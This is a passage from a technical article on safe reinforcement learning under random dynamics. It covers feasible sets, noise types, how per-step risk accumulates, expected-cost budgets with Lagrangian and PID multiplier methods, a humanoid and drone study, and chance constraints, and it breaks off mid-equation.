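# Safe reinforcement learning under stochastic dynamics

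## Safety in reinforcement learning and what random dynamics change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep the system it controls out of certain states, such as a car in contact with a pedestrian or a walking robot lying on the floor. Many methods come with a proof that the trained controller stays safe, but many of these proofs assume that an action in a given situation has exactly one outcome. Wind, wheel slip and imprecise motors make the same action lead to different results, so a guarantee from the noise-free case can weaken or disappear.

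### The basic vocabulary

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) give a typical definition in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the system is in a state s, which includes everything about the present that matters for the future. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state is its distance from the obstacle and its speed. The controller chooses an action a, such as how hard to brake. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. The dynamics are deterministic if, for every state and action, one next state has probability one; otherwise they are stochastic. A policy π gives, for each state, either an action or a probability distribution from which the controller samples one.

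A reward r(s, a) scores each step. A reward t steps ahead gets the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of one received now, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. Discounting is reasonable for reward but awkward for harm, since a crash after 1,000 steps is as bad as a crash now.

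Researchers therefore often define safety with a separate constraint function, h. It assigns each state a number that is zero or less if the state is allowed and positive if it is a violation. The allowed states form the safe set. In the strictest version of the problem, the policy must maximize reward while keeping h at or below zero at every step, with no time limit.

### Why a state can be safe and already lost

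Avoiding actions that lead straight into a violation is not enough to meet that requirement, as an emergency braking task in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows. A car drives towards a fixed obstacle, and a violation occurs when its distance to the obstacle falls below zero. Its brakes can slow it by at most 10 m/s², so its stopping distance in metres is v²/20, where v is its speed in metres per second. It needs 20 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 45 metres from 30 m/s. A car travelling at 30 m/s with 40 metres to go has not yet violated the constraint, but it will hit the obstacle however it brakes.

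Yang and colleagues show a controller failing in this way. It plans five steps of a tenth of a second each and checks the constraint only within that half-second. Because the reward penalises hard braking, the controller delays braking. By the time the obstacle enters the planning window, even full braking is too late.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states irrecoverable, meaning that no violation has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to one. They assume an upper limit on the time between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation, which for a car is the time it needs to stop. Given that limit, they calculate a penalty for violations large enough that the highest-scoring policy never takes an unsafe action. The argument compares an action after which the system can stay safe forever with one after which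 a violation is certain within a known number of steps, but under noise there may be no action of either kind.

The states that are not lost make up the feasible set, a term with two meanings. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy never causes a violation, while the largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can avoid violations. A half-trained policy's feasible set may be only a small part of the largest one, and Yang and colleagues describe training as gradually expanding the policy's own set. *FAITH* (2026) builds on the largest set and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) on the set of the policy in training. Both assume deterministic dynamics.

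Designers cannot check infinitely many future steps one at a time, so they look for a safety certificate, a function or proof from which safety follows. For the car, take F = v²/20 − d, the stopping distance minus the remaining distance d. When F ≤ 0, d is at least v²/20 and so cannot be negative, which means the constraint currently holds. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the remaining distance (treating the motion as smooth), so F does not rise. A car that starts with F ≤ 0 can therefore keep F ≤ 0 until it stops. A controller can test this one inequality before each action instead of checking every future step. Barrier functions and reachability values are two common families of certificate.

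This argument depends on F not rising, but noise can make it rise. Suppose the car is exactly on the boundary, with F = 0 and the brakes fully on, and gusts shift its position slightly at each step, forwards or backwards with equal chance. After one step, F is above zero half the time, though a later gust may push it back down. The sign of F therefore no longer separates cars that will stop from those that will not.

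Ganai and colleagues classify fourteen works on reachability-based methods by the type of noise each considers. Five assume no noise, five assume an adversarial, worst-case disturbance, one assumes plain stochastic dynamics, and three are mixed or special cases. Their survey covers only this family of methods, and some other work includes noise in the problem formulation from the start. For example, *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates the problem as maximizing expected reward over a finite horizon, subject to a specified minimum probability of staying in the safe set throughout.

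### Where the randomness comes from

"Random" can mean several things that call for different treatment, and a system simple enough to compute by hand helps to distinguish them. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives such a system in a footnote. The state is a single number, the next state equals the action plus noise, and the safe states lie between −1 and 1. The safest action is always 0, the middle of that range. Suppose for now that the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25. With the action at 0, a violation requires a draw more than four standard deviations from the mean, which happens in about 0.006% of steps, or one in 16,000.

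Process noise is randomness in the world outside the controller. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, write it as a random term added to a fixed function of state and action to give the next state. Action noise arises between the command and its execution, as when the controller commands 0 and the motor delivers 0.1. In the one-dimensional system the two are equivalent because both add to the action. In a car they differ, because a gust affects the car even when it is coasting, while a brake error matters only when the car brakes. Process noise and action noise together make the dynamics stochastic. The designer usually cannot remove them, and they are the main concern from here on.

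The policy can also be random, since many learning algorithms sample their actions in order to learn from trying different things. If the policy in the example spreads its action around 0 with its own standard deviation of 0.25, the combined standard deviation rises to 0.35 and the violation rate to 0.47% a step, more than seventy times the earlier figure. Unlike the randomness in the dynamics, this randomness can be removed after training by having the controller always take the mean action.

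Violations can also come from ignorance of the dynamics, which can look just like noise in a log of errors. Suppose that the actuator adds a constant 0.3 to every action and nobody knows it. Action 0 now violates the constraint in 0.26% of steps. After 100 observations, the average error gives an estimate of the offset with a standard error of 0.025. The controller can subtract this estimate from its actions, which lowers the violation rate to about 0.007%. More observations would not bring the rate below 0.006%, because the noise alone causes that many violations.

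Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric if not. Curi and colleagues model the two separately. They keep the noise term fixed and use a set of plausible models to represent what the designer does not yet know. This set usually shrinks as data come in. Thomas and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data, each of which predicts both a next state and a spread around it. The predicted spread is meant to capture the noise, and disagreement between the networks is meant to capture the lack of knowledge. A designer who confuses the two kinds of uncertainty will either wait for data that cannot help or give up on reducing a risk that a few more measurements would remove.

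### Small risks add up

A rate of one violation in 16,000 steps is negligible over a single step, but the measure that matters for a machine in use is the violation probability, the chance of at least one violation over the whole run. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) expresses the chance of staying safe as the expected value of a product, with one factor per step that equals 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not. A single unsafe state makes the whole product zero, even if every later state is safe.

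The steps in the example are independent, so if each step fails with probability p, a run of K steps survives with probability (1 − p)^K. The noise in Cosner and colleagues' footnote has a standard deviation of 1, so each step fails with probability 31.7% even under the best action. The table compares this noise with smaller and bounded noise, always with action 0.

| Noise | Violations per step | Survive 10 steps | Survive 1,000 steps | Survive 100,000 steps | Survive for ever |
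|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 31.7% | 2% | practically none | practically none | none |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.006% | 99.9% | 94% | 0.2% | none |
| Uniform between −1.1 and 1.1 | 9.1% | 39% | practically none | practically none | none |
| Any noise between −0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | all | all | all | all |

The braking task runs at ten steps a second. A controller that is safe in 99.994% of its steps has a 6% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, which take under two minutes, and will almost certainly fail within 100,000 steps, which take less than three hours.

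Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, identify this build-up as the weakness of methods that enforce safety with high probability at each moment. These methods need little computation because they look only at the immediate future. Propagating uncertainty over a long future is accurate but can take too much computation for a controller that must react in real time.

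To keep the probability of a violation over 1,000 steps to 1%, a designer needs a per-step rate of about 0.001%. This target is still safe when steps are not independent, because the number of steps times the worst per-step rate is an upper limit on the total. Reaching it may take only a small reduction in noise. In the example, reducing the noise from 0.25 to 0.226, roughly a tenth, lowers the risk over 1,000 steps from 6% to 1%, because the tails of a Gaussian thin out quickly. The same reduction would lower the risk less if the noise had heavier tails.

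### Bounded and unbounded noise

The last column of the table does not depend on how small the noise is. Gaussian noise has unbounded support, so any value, however large, has some chance of occurring. In the example, this leaves a fixed chance of failure at every step, so the system eventually fails if it runs forever. Curi and colleagues make the same observation for any closed and bounded safe set when the next state is pure Gaussian noise, so they require safety only over a finite number of steps K, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) likewise replaces the deterministic notion of a set that the system never leaves with a K-step probability.

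Some systems have a positive chance of staying safe forever even under unbounded noise. For example, a walker who drifts steadily away from a cliff, with unlimited safe ground ahead, may never fall even if each step has a Gaussian error. The impossibility of staying safe forever depends on a safe region of limited size and noise that can push the system out of it from anywhere inside. Most engineering problems meet both conditions.

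Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider noise that stays within a known range and can come arbitrarily close to any value in it. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no noise value in the range can push the system out of. Roughly, without such a set, every safe state would have some sequence of noise values leading out of the safe set. From any safe state, the chance of escaping within some fixed number of steps would then be at least some positive minimum, and the system would face that chance repeatedly until it escaped.

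Under action 0 and noise of magnitude at most 0.9, the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 is such a set. If the limit is raised to 1.1, no such set exists, because the noise spans 2.2 and the safe interval only 2. A bound on the noise therefore helps only if the controller can compensate for noise of that size.

Real disturbances are presumably all bounded, but to use a bounded model the designer has to know the bound. Cutting off Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 at ±0.9 changes only about 3 draws in 10,000, yet the system with the truncated noise is safe forever, while the one with the original noise almost certainly fails within 100,000 steps. A log of 1,000 steps from the original system has about a 73% chance of containing no draw beyond ±0.9, so the designer often cannot tell from a log of that length which system produced it.

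The bounded model also reduces reward. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) notes that robust control, which designs against the worst disturbance in a known range, loses effectiveness when the range is infinite. Cosner and colleagues object that even with a finite range, it guards against disturbances that are uncommon in practice. Suppose that reward in the example grows with the action, so that running near the upper edge earns more. A designer who wants certainty against noise of up to 0.9 must keep the action at or below 0.1. If the noise is the cut-off Gaussian, and the task lasts ten steps with a tolerated risk of 1%, an action of about 0.23 is acceptable. This action earns more than twice the reward, with a risk that the designer can state in advance.

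### Feasibility by degrees

A state either belongs to the feasible set or does not when the dynamics are noise-free. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that noise means future states are no longer uniquely determined, and it uses the likelihood of being feasible instead. Thomas and colleagues similarly use a probability p to classify states as p-irrecoverable or p-safe in an appendix that extends their noise-free theory. The feasible set becomes the set of states from which some policy keeps the system safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − δ, so it depends on K and δ.

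In the one-dimensional system, the feasible set changes abruptly with the tolerated risk. The next state depends only on the action, so every safe state has the same chance of survival, which is 94% with noise of 0.25 and a horizon of 1,000 steps. The feasible set is therefore the whole interval if the designer tolerates a 10% risk, but empty if the designer tolerates only 5%.

The car is a more typical case. Suppose its brakes deliver the full 10 m/s² on nine stops out of ten and only 8 m/s² on the tenth, when the road is wet. At 20 m/s it needs 20 metres to stop on a dry road and 25 on a wet one. With 26 metres to go it can always stop, with 19 it never can, and with 22 it can stop nine times in ten. The sharp boundary of the noise-free problem has become a band, which at this speed runs from 20 to 25 metres. Whether a state in that band counts as "feasible" depends as much on how much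 risk the designer accepts as on the car.

The distinction between one policy and the best policy still applies under random dynamics. Wang and colleagues define two probabilities of staying safe, one under the current policy and one under the best available policy. If the first is low and the second is high, a better policy could still keep the system safe. If both are low, no available policy is likely to keep the system safe, and the designer has to relax the requirements or build a system with less random dynamics.

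### The designer's decisions

The designer first specifies which states count as violations and how long the system must avoid them. The horizon deserves as much thought as the unsafe states, because a controller that is very likely to stay safe for ten steps can still be almost certain to reach a violation within 100,000.

The designer then chooses the form of the safety requirement. A budget on expected cost is a common choice, and a limit on the probability or severity of harm is stricter. Some requirements can be met mainly because they are weak. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) constrains the expected state because this keeps the problem solvable when the noise is unbounded. In the one-dimensional system with noise of standard deviation 1, the expected state is always 0, so such a constraint is always satisfied, yet 98% of runs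 leave the safe set within ten steps. This is less of a problem when the noise is bounded, because the designer can tighten the limits on the expected state to leave room for the noise.

Once the requirement is fixed, the designer needs a safety value for the policy to learn from, either the worst outcome possible from a state or the probability of staying safe from that state. If the application requires a proof, its strength is limited by what the designer knows about the noise, which may be a hard bound, a full distribution or only a set of samples. The designer then decides whether to let the policy act alone or to add a component that overrides risky actions at run time.

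The last two issues are testing and deciding how much reward to give up for safety. Testing is difficult because the controller with a 6% risk over 1,000 steps will pass a single test run of that length 94% of the time.

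## Setting a budget on expected cost

The most common way to write a safety requirement into a reinforcement learning problem is to put a budget on expected cost. The designer defines a cost c(s, a) for each step, for example 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and a budget d that the expected total must not exceed. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the notation of *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task is to

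maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π and J_c(π) is the same sum for costs. Both are averages over everything random in a run: the starting state, the policy's choices and the dynamics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey about radio networks, calls constrained reinforcement learning the predominant paradigm in the safe branch of the field.

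### From a budget to a price

If the problem is finite and the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. Most robots are too complicated for that, so designers usually turn the budget into a price. They solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. Once λ is fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes, so any standard algorithm can handle it. The difficulty is that nobody knows the right price in advance. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the usual loop, which learns the price and the policy together:

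1. Run the current policy several times and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost over the runs to estimate J_c.
3. Replace λ with λ + K(J_c − d), or with zero if that is negative. K is a small step size.
4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases J_r − λJ_c, then return to step 1.

Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per run, K is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the first policy averages 65 unsafe steps, λ rises to 0.4. If the next averages 45, λ rises to 0.6. λ keeps rising while the average is above 25 and falls when it is below. Stooke and colleagues also divide the objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not cause huge changes to the policy. At λ = 99, reward has a weight of 1% in each update.

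CMDPs have no duality gap, so solving for the best λ gives the same reward as solving the original constrained problem. With unlimited data, the method converges to the optimal policy. But the convergence proofs assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies along the way may exceed the budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* notes that Lagrangian methods guarantee the budget only in expectation, and only once training has converged.

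Removing a policy's randomness after training can put it over budget, because the best policy in a CMDP sometimes has to be random. Suppose a fast route has a cost of 4, a slow route has a cost of 0 and the budget is 3. The best policy takes the fast route in three runs out of four, for an expected cost of 3. If the designer then makes it always take its most probable route, the expected cost rises to 4.

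### Trust regions and faster multipliers

Early work on deep networks tried to keep every policy within budget during training, not only the last one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) restricts each update to a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which the action probabilities change only a little. CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate how a nearby policy would change the reward and the cost, then picks the nearby policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the budget.

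The estimates become less accurate as the policy moves away from the data. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2κ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where κ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can add to the expected cost in the worst state. The denominator makes this a weak guarantee. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the overshoot can be as large as 1,400ε. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost of a run can never exceed 100, so the bound tells the designer something only if ε is below about 0.07. It also takes the current policy's cost as known, whereas under noise the program has to estimate it from a limited number of runs.

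CPO is also slower and more complicated than the Lagrangian loop. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals past hazards, where simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. They therefore keep the loop and fix its main fault, oscillation. Because λ accumulates the amount by which the cost has exceeded the budget, it keeps rising until the cost is back down to the budget. λ is then at its highest, so the cost continues to fall. As λ declines, the policy takes more risks and the cost exceeds the budget again.

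Control engineers see the same pattern in controllers that respond only to accumulated error. The standard remedy is a PID controller, which also responds to the present error and its rate of change. In the PID version of the update, λ has one term for the accumulated excess cost, one for the current excess and one for any increase in cost since the last update. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot and budgets from 50 to 200, the term for the current excess damped the oscillations in cost and kept the reward high. Making the old update faster also stopped these oscillations, but it lowered the reward because λ swung between extremes and the policy could not learn steadily.

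The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers PID control of the multiplier and the newer active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) applies ADRC by treating all unknown influences on the cost as one disturbance, which the controller estimates and cancels. The PID and classic updates are, in form, special cases of this method. The paper tests the method only in simulation.

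Augmented Lagrangian methods add a quadratic penalty for exceeding the budget, which takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this penalty with a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. It notes that instability is a known problem even with a single multiplier, and that a network can make it worse by penalising safe areas near a hazard. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian to seek convergence of the final policy. This matters in practice because a designer deploys one policy, and some proofs cover only the average over training.

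### What an expected cost hides

Better control of the multiplier brings the expected cost to the budget sooner and keeps it there, but it doesn't fix a problem with using the expectation itself.

Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and compare two policies. The grazing policy enters the unsafe set for exactly one step in every run, so its expected cost is 1. The crashing policy stays safe in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it fails and stays unsafe for 100 steps, so its expected cost is also 0.01 × 100 = 1. The grazing policy has a violation probability of 100% and the crashing policy 1%, but both meet a budget of 1, so training under that budget will favor whichever earns more reward.

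With random dynamics, an expected cost of 0.5 can mean one unsafe step in half of the runs or 50 unsafe steps in 1% of them. This ambiguity would disappear if the starting state, the policy and the dynamics were all deterministic. There would then be only one possible run, and its cost would be a whole number, so any budget below 1 would rule out violations.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object to budgets because a CMDP can accept violations in every run as long as the total is small enough. This makes budgets unsuitable for a car that must not hit a pedestrian even once. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that choosing the budget often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment.

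### Turning the budget into a limit on violation probability

A simple inequality repairs much of this. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. If the run has no violation, N is 0. If it has any, N is at least 1. So N is never smaller than an indicator that equals 1 when the run contains a violation and 0 when it does not. Taking the expectation of both gives

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[N].

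If the designer sets the budget on expected unsafe steps to δ, the violation probability is at most δ. This bound holds for any kind of noise, even if the steps are not independent. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They use the bound because the expected number of unsafe steps is a sum over steps, like reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise it.

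How strict a budget on expected cost is depends on how long violations last. The expected cost equals the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a run that fails, which is 100 for the crashing policy. If a designer will accept a failure in 1% of runs and sets the budget to 0.01, the crashing policy meets it only if it fails in at most 1 run in 10,000. This is a hundred times stricter than the designer wanted, and the policy may have to give up a lot of reward to meet it.

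If violations are brief, we lose very little by using the inequality. An example is the one-dimensional system from the previous section, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, a safe range from −1 to 1 and runs of 1,000 steps. Suppose the action must lie between 0 and 1 and each step earns a reward equal to the action. The best policy under a budget is then to repeat the largest action the budget allows.

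| Budget (expected unsafe steps per run) | Largest action allowed | Multiplier λ | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 74 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | about 800 | 9.5% |
| 0.063 | 0 | no finite value | 6% |

A budget of 0.1 guarantees a violation probability of at most 10%, and the true probability is 9.5%. The bound is close because a violation in this system usually lasts one step. Under budgets of 1 and 10, most runs contain a violation, even though these budgets are small relative to the 1,000 steps in a run.

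A designer can also make the expected cost equal the violation probability by ending each run at its first violation or by counting only the first one. A failing run then has a cost of exactly 1, so the budget becomes a joint chance constraint.

Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost by using the budget instead of directly limiting the violation probability. Over 1,000 steps, a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%. Any policy that meets this 1% limit has at most 10 expected unsafe steps, because each step is unsafe with probability at most 1%. The best policy under the probability limit therefore earns no more than the best policy under a budget of 10. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the budget, so the loss is at most the multiplier at the budget of 0.01 times the difference between the two budgets.

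The proof assumes that the policy class can represent any policy. The bound on the loss goes to zero with δ only if the multiplier does not grow too fast, and Chen and colleagues warn that the multiplier depends on δ. In the one-dimensional example, it grows very fast. For a violation probability of 10%, the bound is about 80,000 in a task where no policy can earn more than 1,000. So the theorem shows which quantities matter, but a designer who wants to know the actual loss will usually have to train both ways and compare.

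### A humanoid and a drone trained on this cost

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) builds its safety cost from the same inequality and tests the resulting policies on real robots. In a run of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), so the total is N − δ, where N is the number of unsafe steps. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero is the same as requiring E[N] ≤ δ. The paper sets δ to 0.1 for a Unitree G1 humanoid and 0.05 for a Crazyflie, a small drone.

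In practice they smooth the cost. A state well inside the safe set gets nearly the full credit, and the credit shrinks towards zero at the boundary, so even a run without a violation gives some information about how close it came to one. With δ = 0.1 and 500 steps, the credit is at most 0.0002 per step, while an unsafe step has a cost of almost 1. Their theory also covers a direct limit on violation probability, but they found that training on it tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse.

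Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, has no multiplier. It starts each update by computing the change that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, would make to maximise reward alone. RSGF-RL makes that change if it satisfies an inequality built from the estimated safety cost and its gradient. Otherwise, it looks for the closest change that does, and if none exists, it moves in the direction that lowers the safety cost.

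Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the budget, with high probability every later policy exceeds it by at most a fixed margin. The margin is the bias in the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks with more runs. If the first policy is over budget, the excess decays towards the same margin. This guarantee is stronger than the Lagrangian loop's because it covers the whole of training.

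The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The squatting task used about 6,000 updates, and a run that is unsafe throughout has a discounted cost of about 99. With costs that large, the theorem requires about 26 million runs per update to keep the sampling error in the estimated cost to at most 0.1, with 95% confidence over all the updates. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations, each advancing 24 steps between updates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the condition on the number of runs or the one on step size.

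Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the inequality limits the violation probability only to δ times a factor that grows quickly with the length of the run. The humanoid's ten-second episodes contain 500 steps, which makes the factor about 30 and the limit about 3. The drone's episodes contain 1,000 steps, which makes the limit about 115. Both limits exceed 1, so they don't constrain the probability. Mestres and colleagues show how to restore the guarantee by tightening the cost, which makes the policy more conservative, but they report that γ below 1 worked better in practice.

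The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulations with random pushes, friction and sensor errors. The safety requirements limited its posture. In the squatting task, for instance, the robot's base had to stay at least 0.4 metres above the ground. The drone had to reach changing targets while some obstacles moved at random and others flew towards it.

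Over five training runs per method, RSGF-RL violated the constraints much less often than plain PPO and eventually earned similar reward on the walking task. On the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, the standard Lagrangian method, and performed very similarly. Plain PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well if the penalty had the right weight, but the right weight varied a lot between tasks. For the drone, larger penalties made PPO training unstable.

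The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These runs show that the policies can transfer to real machines. The paper gives no failure rate for them, so a designer could not use the runs to check a violation probability of 5% or 10%.

### How training fails under noise

Training can fail to meet a budget even when the budget is the right requirement. Random dynamics cause several kinds of failure, and each produces a recognisable pattern in the training logs.

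Rare violations are often missing from the data. Suppose that the crashing policy has reached its target of one failure in 10,000 runs, and that each update uses a batch of 100 runs. About 99% of batches then contain no failure, so the estimated cost is zero and λ falls by 0.01K. Roughly one batch in a hundred contains a failure, which raises the estimated cost to 1 and λ by 0.99K. The two effects cancel over a long period, but for most of that period λ is falling and the policy is taking more risks, with no failures in the data to correct it.

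A batch would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of containing a failure. Using a cost that starts before the violation does, like the smoothed cost in RSGF-RL, takes fewer runs. A cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current state, also helps because it retains some information from earlier batches. Both can be wrong about the states that matter most, so neither can replace observing failures.

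Noise also makes oscillation worse. If the crashing policy fails in 1% of runs, its expected cost is 1, but the estimate from 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 1, and more than a third of such batches show no failure. A multiplier that responds quickly will react to these random changes, which is why Stooke and colleagues smooth the signals for the faster terms of their PID update. In the logs, the cost and the multiplier oscillate, with the multiplier lagging by about a quarter of a cycle. The average cost over training can be within budget while half of the policies exceed it, so a designer should measure the cost of the specific policy that will be deployed. Stooke and colleagues add up only the excess over the budget, so that periods under budget cannot cancel periods over it.

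The right value for the multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer makes all rewards ten times larger, that value becomes ten times larger too, and the multiplier takes much longer to reach it with the old settings. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. On a simple Safety Gym task, training then went almost the same way whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

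Discounting can hide late violations. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at time 500 is weighted by 0.99^500, or about 0.007. A policy that is certain to enter the unsafe set for one step at that time has a discounted cost of about 0.007, which is within a budget of 0.01. A policy can therefore meet the budget by postponing harm. When this happens, the discounted cost is within budget but the undiscounted count of unsafe steps per run is well above it.

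Paternain and colleagues show that guaranteeing a violation probability of at most δ up to time T requires a discounted budget of δγ^T, which for 500 steps is about 150 times tighter than δ. Stooke and colleagues avoid this tighter budget in their experiments by leaving the constraint cost undiscounted, which is possible because their runs have a fixed length.

Under noise, using a budget of zero to enforce a hard safety requirement can remove nearly all of the reward. In the one-dimensional example, even the safest policy has 0.063 expected unsafe steps per run, so no policy meets a smaller budget. The estimated cost can never fall below a budget of zero, so the multiplier never decreases, and every failure raises it. As it grows, reward has less weight in the updates, and the policy ends up at action 0, which earns nothing and still fails in 6% of runs. The table shows the same effect more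 gradually, as the penalty weight rises from 9 to 74 to about 800. A designer who sees in the logs that the multiplier only rises and the reward falls towards zero should first train a policy on cost alone to find out how low the cost can go, and then set the budget above that.

### When a budget is the right requirement

Many costs add up, and a budget suits them well. Stooke and colleagues give the example of wear on a robot's parts or its surroundings. Ten scrapes are about ten times as bad as one, and it makes little difference whether they happen in one run or in ten. Radio networks have similar service agreements and fairness targets. An operator can sensibly accept somewhat more cost in return for better performance, and the multiplier gives the amount of performance that one unit of cost is worth.

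A budget is also usually easier to set than a penalty, because it is easier to decide how many unsafe steps are acceptable than how much reward to subtract for each one. Paternain and colleagues show that the two can reach the same set of trade-offs between reward and safety, but it is hard to work out what level of safety a given penalty weight will produce. To enforce a budget, a basic Lagrangian method adds little more than one multiplier and a cost critic to an existing algorithm.

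Even when the first violation is what matters, a budget that counts every unsafe step gives the policy a reason to return to safety after a violation, because each further unsafe step adds to the total. A limit on violation probability gives no such reason, because the run already counts as a failure.

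## Limiting the probability or the tail of harm

When the first violation is the disaster, a designer can limit its probability directly. For a run of N steps, the requirement is

P(s₀, s₁, …, s_N are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe step to at most δ. With δ = 0.01, that probability is at most 1%, and a run with fifty unsafe steps counts the same as a run with one.

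### One limit for the whole run

Many controllers instead limit the risk at each step, requiring that the next state be safe with at least a stated probability given the present state. This is easier to check, but it does not determine how often a run fails. For example, if each step of a 1,000-step run is unsafe with probability 0.1% and the steps are independent, 63% of runs contain a violation. With the same probability per step, only 0.1% of runs contain a violation if the cause is a brake fault that affects one run in a thousand and makes every step of that run unsafe.

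A limit of δ/N at each step guarantees a limit of δ over the run, because the chance of any unsafe step is at most the sum of the per-step risks (Boole's inequality). Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, warn that this can be conservative. In the brake-fault case, a 1% limit on the run becomes 0.001% per step, which rules out a controller that fails in only one run in a thousand. Some methods divide δ unevenly, so that a robot can use most of it at a narrow gap and little on open ground. This helps when danger varies along the route, but it still counts a run once for every unsafe step in it.

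The joint constraint is harder to handle because no per-step cost turns it into an ordinary expected sum. Suppose a system has one safe and one unsafe state, and each run lasts two steps. Under one policy, 10% of runs are unsafe at both steps. Under another, 10% are unsafe only at the first step and a different 10% only at the second. With both policies, each step is unsafe 10% of the time, so any cost that depends on the current state has the same expected total. But the probability that a run is unsafe at least once is 10% under the first policy and 20% under the second.

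The state does not record whether the run has already failed. A binary variable, ξ, can add this record by starting at 1 and dropping permanently to 0 at the first unsafe state. If the cost at each step is the decrease in ξ, only the first violation counts, so the expected total cost is the violation probability, as in the previous section. On the enlarged state (s, ξ), the joint constraint is a limit on expected cost, and a designer can assign a penalty λ to failure as before.

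Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every state, now applies. Control engineers usually minimise an operating cost such as fuel, where reinforcement learning maximises reward. Let W(s) be the lowest expected operating cost from state s once the run has failed, and J(s) the lowest expected total of operating cost and failure price while the run is still safe. Then

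J(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

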